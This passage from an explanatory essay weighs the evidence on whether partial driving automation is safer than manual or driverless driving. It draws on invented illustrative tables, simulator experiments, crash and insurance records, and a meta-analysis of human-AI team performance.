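The next table, also invented, shows how much the result depends on how fast m rises as f falls. Each time f halves, m rises by a factor of about 2.6 in the "steep" columns, until m reaches 100%, and by a factor of about 1.4 in the "gentle" columns.

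| f | m (steep) | Crashes (steep) | m (gentle) | Crashes (gentle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 1.1 | 0.16% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 0.35% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 65% | 3.3 | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 |

If m more than doubles each time f halves, safety gets worse as the software improves. If m less than doubles, every improvement makes driving safer, so there is no dangerous middle stage, even though drivers pay less and less attention.

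The dip must end eventually, because m can't exceed 100%. On the steep path, m reaches 100% when f is about 3.7. From then on, every failure leads to a crash, so any further improvement in the software reduces crashes, and the car becomes safer than a manual one once it fails less than once per million km.

The general claim that partial automation is worse than either alternative therefore depends on how steeply m rises as f falls, which is hard to measure. At 20 failures per million km, observing 100 failures would take about 5 million km of driving, or 50,000 hours in a simulator running at 100 km/h. Experimenters therefore make failures far more frequent and have to guess how people would behave if failures were rare. The complacency experiments described earlier suggest that m rises as people get used to a reliable machine, but they don't show whether it more than doubles when f halves.

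### More automation, worse recovery

The largest body of evidence concerns the related question of how people cope with a failure when the machine had been doing more of the task. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them co-wrote. They call its main finding the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improved performance while the machine worked but worsened it when the machine failed.

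The meta-analysis ranked systems by how far the automation went through four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In medicine, for example, a machine could draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a drug or give the drug itself. It then calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure.

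The trade-off was much stronger in six studies that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose what to do. The averages there were +0.68 and, for performance after a failure, −0.90. The second figure is uncertain because only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure. If it is right, it matters for cars, because a blind-spot light only informs the driver, whereas lane centring and adaptive cruise control choose and apply the steering and speed.

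However, these correlations reflect only the direction of an effect, so a study in which people missed slightly more failures with more automation could get the same score as one in which they missed ten times as many. The meta-analysis also compared machines by how much of the task they did, not by how often they failed. It supports the idea that m rises as drivers do less, but can't show that m rises fast enough to cancel the benefit of better software.

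All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants, so the results may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. A computerised system with varying amounts of automation helped the crews through their procedures. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and their performance when something failed did not get measurably worse.

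Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The computerised system kept working, and could be expected to help with a broken valve.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what they currently were.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect.
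- Nobody measured performance in normal operation, so there was nothing to compare the failures with.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and maintained that there is little evidence for the effect in complex workplaces. In an earlier exchange, they had gone further, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex systems.

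The objection about the valve is the most damaging. In San Antonio, the driver assistance itself missed the hazard, and the nuclear experiment did not include a failure of that sort. But the critics are right that laboratory experiments on students are weak evidence about experts. Most drivers are more like the students, because they have had little or no training with the automation they use.

### Two simulator experiments with frequent failures

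Joost de Winter, who argued for taking turns in the Delft debate, had earlier compared manual driving with several levels of automation. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reported two experiments in which drivers had to step in about once every three minutes.

In one of them, 24 people drove four times through a simulated town with traffic lights. When the automation controlled the speed, it failed silently at two junctions per drive. The car slowed to 11 km/h as if to stop, but the automation switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. The car then rolled through the red light unless the driver braked.

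| Arrangement | Drivers who ran at least one red light |
|---|---|
| Manual | 4 of 24 |
| Automated steering at junctions only | 6 of 24 |
| Automated steering and speed at junctions only | 10 of 24 |
| Automated steering and speed throughout | 8 of 24 |

About twice as many people ran a red light with automated speed control as with manual driving, even though they had to intervene at only two red lights and manual drivers had to stop for every one themselves. With 24 participants, chance could account for some of the difference.

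Drivers did far better when the failure was easy to see. During the fully automated drive, the system also switched off without warning as a pedestrian walked towards the road. All 24 drivers avoided the pedestrian, and they braked almost as soon as they did when driving manually. Drivers have no such clue that something is wrong when the car has already slowed down for a red light. The share of failures people miss therefore depends on what the failure looks like as well as how often failures happen.

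In the other experiment, 27 people followed a car that suddenly braked from 50 km/h to a stop in two seconds, and the automation switched off at that moment. Five drivers hit the car, all while using adaptive cruise control.

| Arrangement | Average gap when the car ahead braked | Average time to brake | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 m | 1.5 s | 0 |
| Cruise control only | 23 m | 1.3 s | 5 |
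| Automated steering only | 41 m | 1.8 s | 0 |
| Both | 21 m | 1.0 s | 0 |

Short following gaps explain the five collisions better than inattention does. Drivers using cruise control reacted slightly faster on average than manual drivers, but the system kept a shorter gap than people chose when driving manually, so they had less room to stop when it failed. Based on the average figures, a manual driver could stop by braking at about 3 metres per second squared, whereas a driver using cruise control needed about 5. A designer could fix that by making the gap longer.

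The drivers with the most automation had the shortest gap, reacted fastest and never crashed. This doesn't fit a simple rule that more automation makes people slower to recover, although 17 of the 27 said automation made them complacent or distracted.

Neither experiment tests the dip in the invented example, because two silent failures in 7 km amount to almost 300,000 per million km, and the drivers knew beforehand that the automation could fail. De Winter and colleagues concluded that people stayed alert. Still, the experiments show that drivers can miss a silent failure even when failures are frequent, which is a bad sign for systems that rarely fail.

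Findings on how closely people watch the road in partly automated cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some earlier studies that recorded many more glances away from the road and others that did not.

### What crash records show

If partial automation were much more dangerous than manual driving, we might expect cars that have it to crash more. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police crash records from 17 US states to compare Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. All of the cars with partial automation also had systems that step in briefly to prevent a crash, so she compared them with cars that had only those systems.

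The table gives the difference associated with partial automation, with the margin of error in brackets.

| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car ahead | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

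The motorway column shows an advantage for cars with Nissan's partial automation, but the advantage was at least as large on slow roads, where people seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

Better headlights are one possible explanation. IIHS (2024) explains that these Rogues had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and that cars with partial automation were more likely to have better ones. The gap in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark, which fits that explanation. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive differently from those who don't.

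Insurance claims gave a similar result. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, studied the same models in 2021. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation made no further difference. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with warning and braking and 25% when adaptive cruise control was added, but partial automation again made no further difference. Cicchino later found that BMWs with cruise control also had a more capable version of emergency braking, so the cruise control may not have caused the additional reduction.

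Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and that people should think of it as a convenience. The same data also contain no convincing evidence that it increases crashes. A large effect could easily go undetected, because nobody knew how often drivers had the system on. In a trial with Volvo's system, drivers used it for only 8% to 20% of their motorway distance on average, depending on the version. If BMW drivers used theirs for 10% of the distance and it doubled their crash risk while it was on, their overall crash rate would be 10% higher, well within the margin of error in the table. If the system halved their risk, the rate would be 5% lower, which would be just as hard to detect.

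Researchers can partly avoid this problem by recording when the system is on. Cicchino cites a study by LeBlanc and colleagues in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise engaged than when driving manually in similar conditions. This is mildly encouraging, but hard braking is a doubtful proxy for crashes here, because a driver who fails to notice a stopped car doesn't brake hard.

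These systems could also prevent only a small share of crashes. Only about 6% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving and it worked perfectly, it could prevent about 3% of crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. The cars in Cicchino's study are also old now, and newer systems could be better or worse.

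### Why carmakers' figures mislead

Some carmakers present partial automation as a safety feature, and Tesla has published crash rates to support this. Tesla compares the rate with Autopilot on to the rate with only the car's other safety systems active. Cicchino reports that the gap between the two shrank when Noah Goodall adjusted for the amount of motorway driving.

Road type can greatly distort such a comparison. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles Americans drove but had only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate on other roads. A system that had no effect on safety, but that people used only on interstates, would appear to cut crashes per mile by about two-thirds compared with driving elsewhere.

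Drivers also choose when to use the automation. Cicchino cites evidence that they use it less on bends, where running off the road is more likely, so the manual figures include more of the difficult driving, even on the same motorway.

The age of the car matters because newer cars have better brakes, crash structures and emergency systems. If a carmaker compares its new cars with the average car on the road, some of the difference will come from emergency braking that the older cars lack. Drivers also differ, since the buyer of an expensive new car may be older than the average motorist or drive at different times.

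Another difficulty is deciding which crashes to count. Wang and Zhou found that the gap to the vehicle ahead often kept getting more dangerous after the system disengaged. A company that counted only crashes with the automation on at impact would leave out cases where the driver took over too late, as well as the Key Largo crash, where Autopilot shut off just before impact.

A fair test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with the automation on and off, and count crashes that happen shortly after a takeover. Carmakers collect much of the data needed, but outsiders usually don't have it.

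### Emergency braking, the machine as backup

The evidence is far better for automatic emergency braking, in which the machine backs up the driver. Cicchino found that Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning hit the car ahead 49% less often on motorways than Rogues without them. Studies covering several carmakers and all types of road found almost the same reduction. Lane-departure prevention, which also intervenes only briefly, reduces the crashes it is meant to prevent by only around 7% to 12%.

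Emergency braking also helps people outside the car, though less reliably. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), IIHS found in 2022 that emergency braking reduced crashes with pedestrians by 27%, but worked less well at night. US pedestrian deaths fell sharply in the first half of 2025, and the report announcing this noted that emergency braking can help but did not attribute the fall to it.

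Bundles of safety features are also linked to fewer insurance claims. The Truth About Cars' *Auto Insurance Institute Claims More Tech Means More Safety* reports that Mazda's most basic bundle, which included emergency braking, was associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people. Larger bundles both added features and used newer versions of the old ones, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much each feature contributed.

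In December 2026, IIHS announced that carmakers had completed a voluntary commitment to fit emergency braking. They equipped at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*. Systems with better test ratings are associated with larger reductions in insurance claims.

The same arithmetic explains why this arrangement, in which the machine catches some of the driver's mistakes, works so well. If the machine catches half of them, crashes fall by half, as long as having it doesn't make drivers less careful, and emergency braking gives them little reason to be.

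Emergency braking in manual cars also lowers the crash rate that partial automation has to beat. In the invented example, suppose that it prevents half of all crashes in a manual car, reducing the rate from 1 to 0.5 per million km. If it also caught half of the failures that the driver of the better system missed, that system's rate would fall from 2 to 1, still twice the manual rate. The driver's break-even share would stay at 5%.

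But emergency braking may catch fewer of the automation's failures than of the driver's. A distracted driver and a radar usually miss things for unrelated reasons, so one can make up for the other. When cruise control fails to respond to an obstacle, however, emergency braking may fail too, as in the BlueCruise crashes. If emergency braking caught none of the automation's failures that the driver missed, the driver could miss only 2.5% of the automation's failures before the car became more dangerous than a manual car with emergency braking.

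### Cars without a driver

In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles have crash rates 68% lower than human drivers'. If manual driving is 1, that is 0.32, compared with the invented 0.1 for driverless vehicles. This supports one part of the claim, that full automation can be safer than manual driving.

The Waymo figure compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in general, not with people supervising BlueCruise or Autopilot, so it does not show that any driverless car would be safer than a supervised one. Waymo also runs its cars in selected areas and gives them remote assistance, while a Level 2 system that works on most roads faces a much wider range of conditions. No published crash data compare manual driving, partial automation and full automation on the same roads.

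On present evidence, a good driverless system is safer than manual driving where it operates, while the safety of partial automation is hard to distinguish from that of manual driving with automatic emergency braking. Experiments support the idea that partial automation could be more dangerous than either manual driving or full automation, but crash records neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### Human-AI teams compared with the better partner

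Researchers have asked a similar question about AI advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The combination usually did better than the people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference.

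The better system in the invented example has the same pattern. The driver and software together have 2 crashes per million km, which is far fewer than the software alone (20) but more than the driver alone (1).

Results varied widely around the average. People and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

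A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the advice. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for overruling a machine that does it better, and Bainbridge's plant operators were in the same position.

Combinations performed worse mainly when people had to make a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. They did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

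These experiments resemble a programmer reviewing an AI agent's proposals more than driving. Participants generally saw the AI's suggestion for each case and had time to consider it. They didn't have to notice unprompted that a machine had stopped working, or take over from it within seconds. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. It now outperforms people on many tasks, and in these experiments adding a person to a better-performing AI tended to make the result worse.
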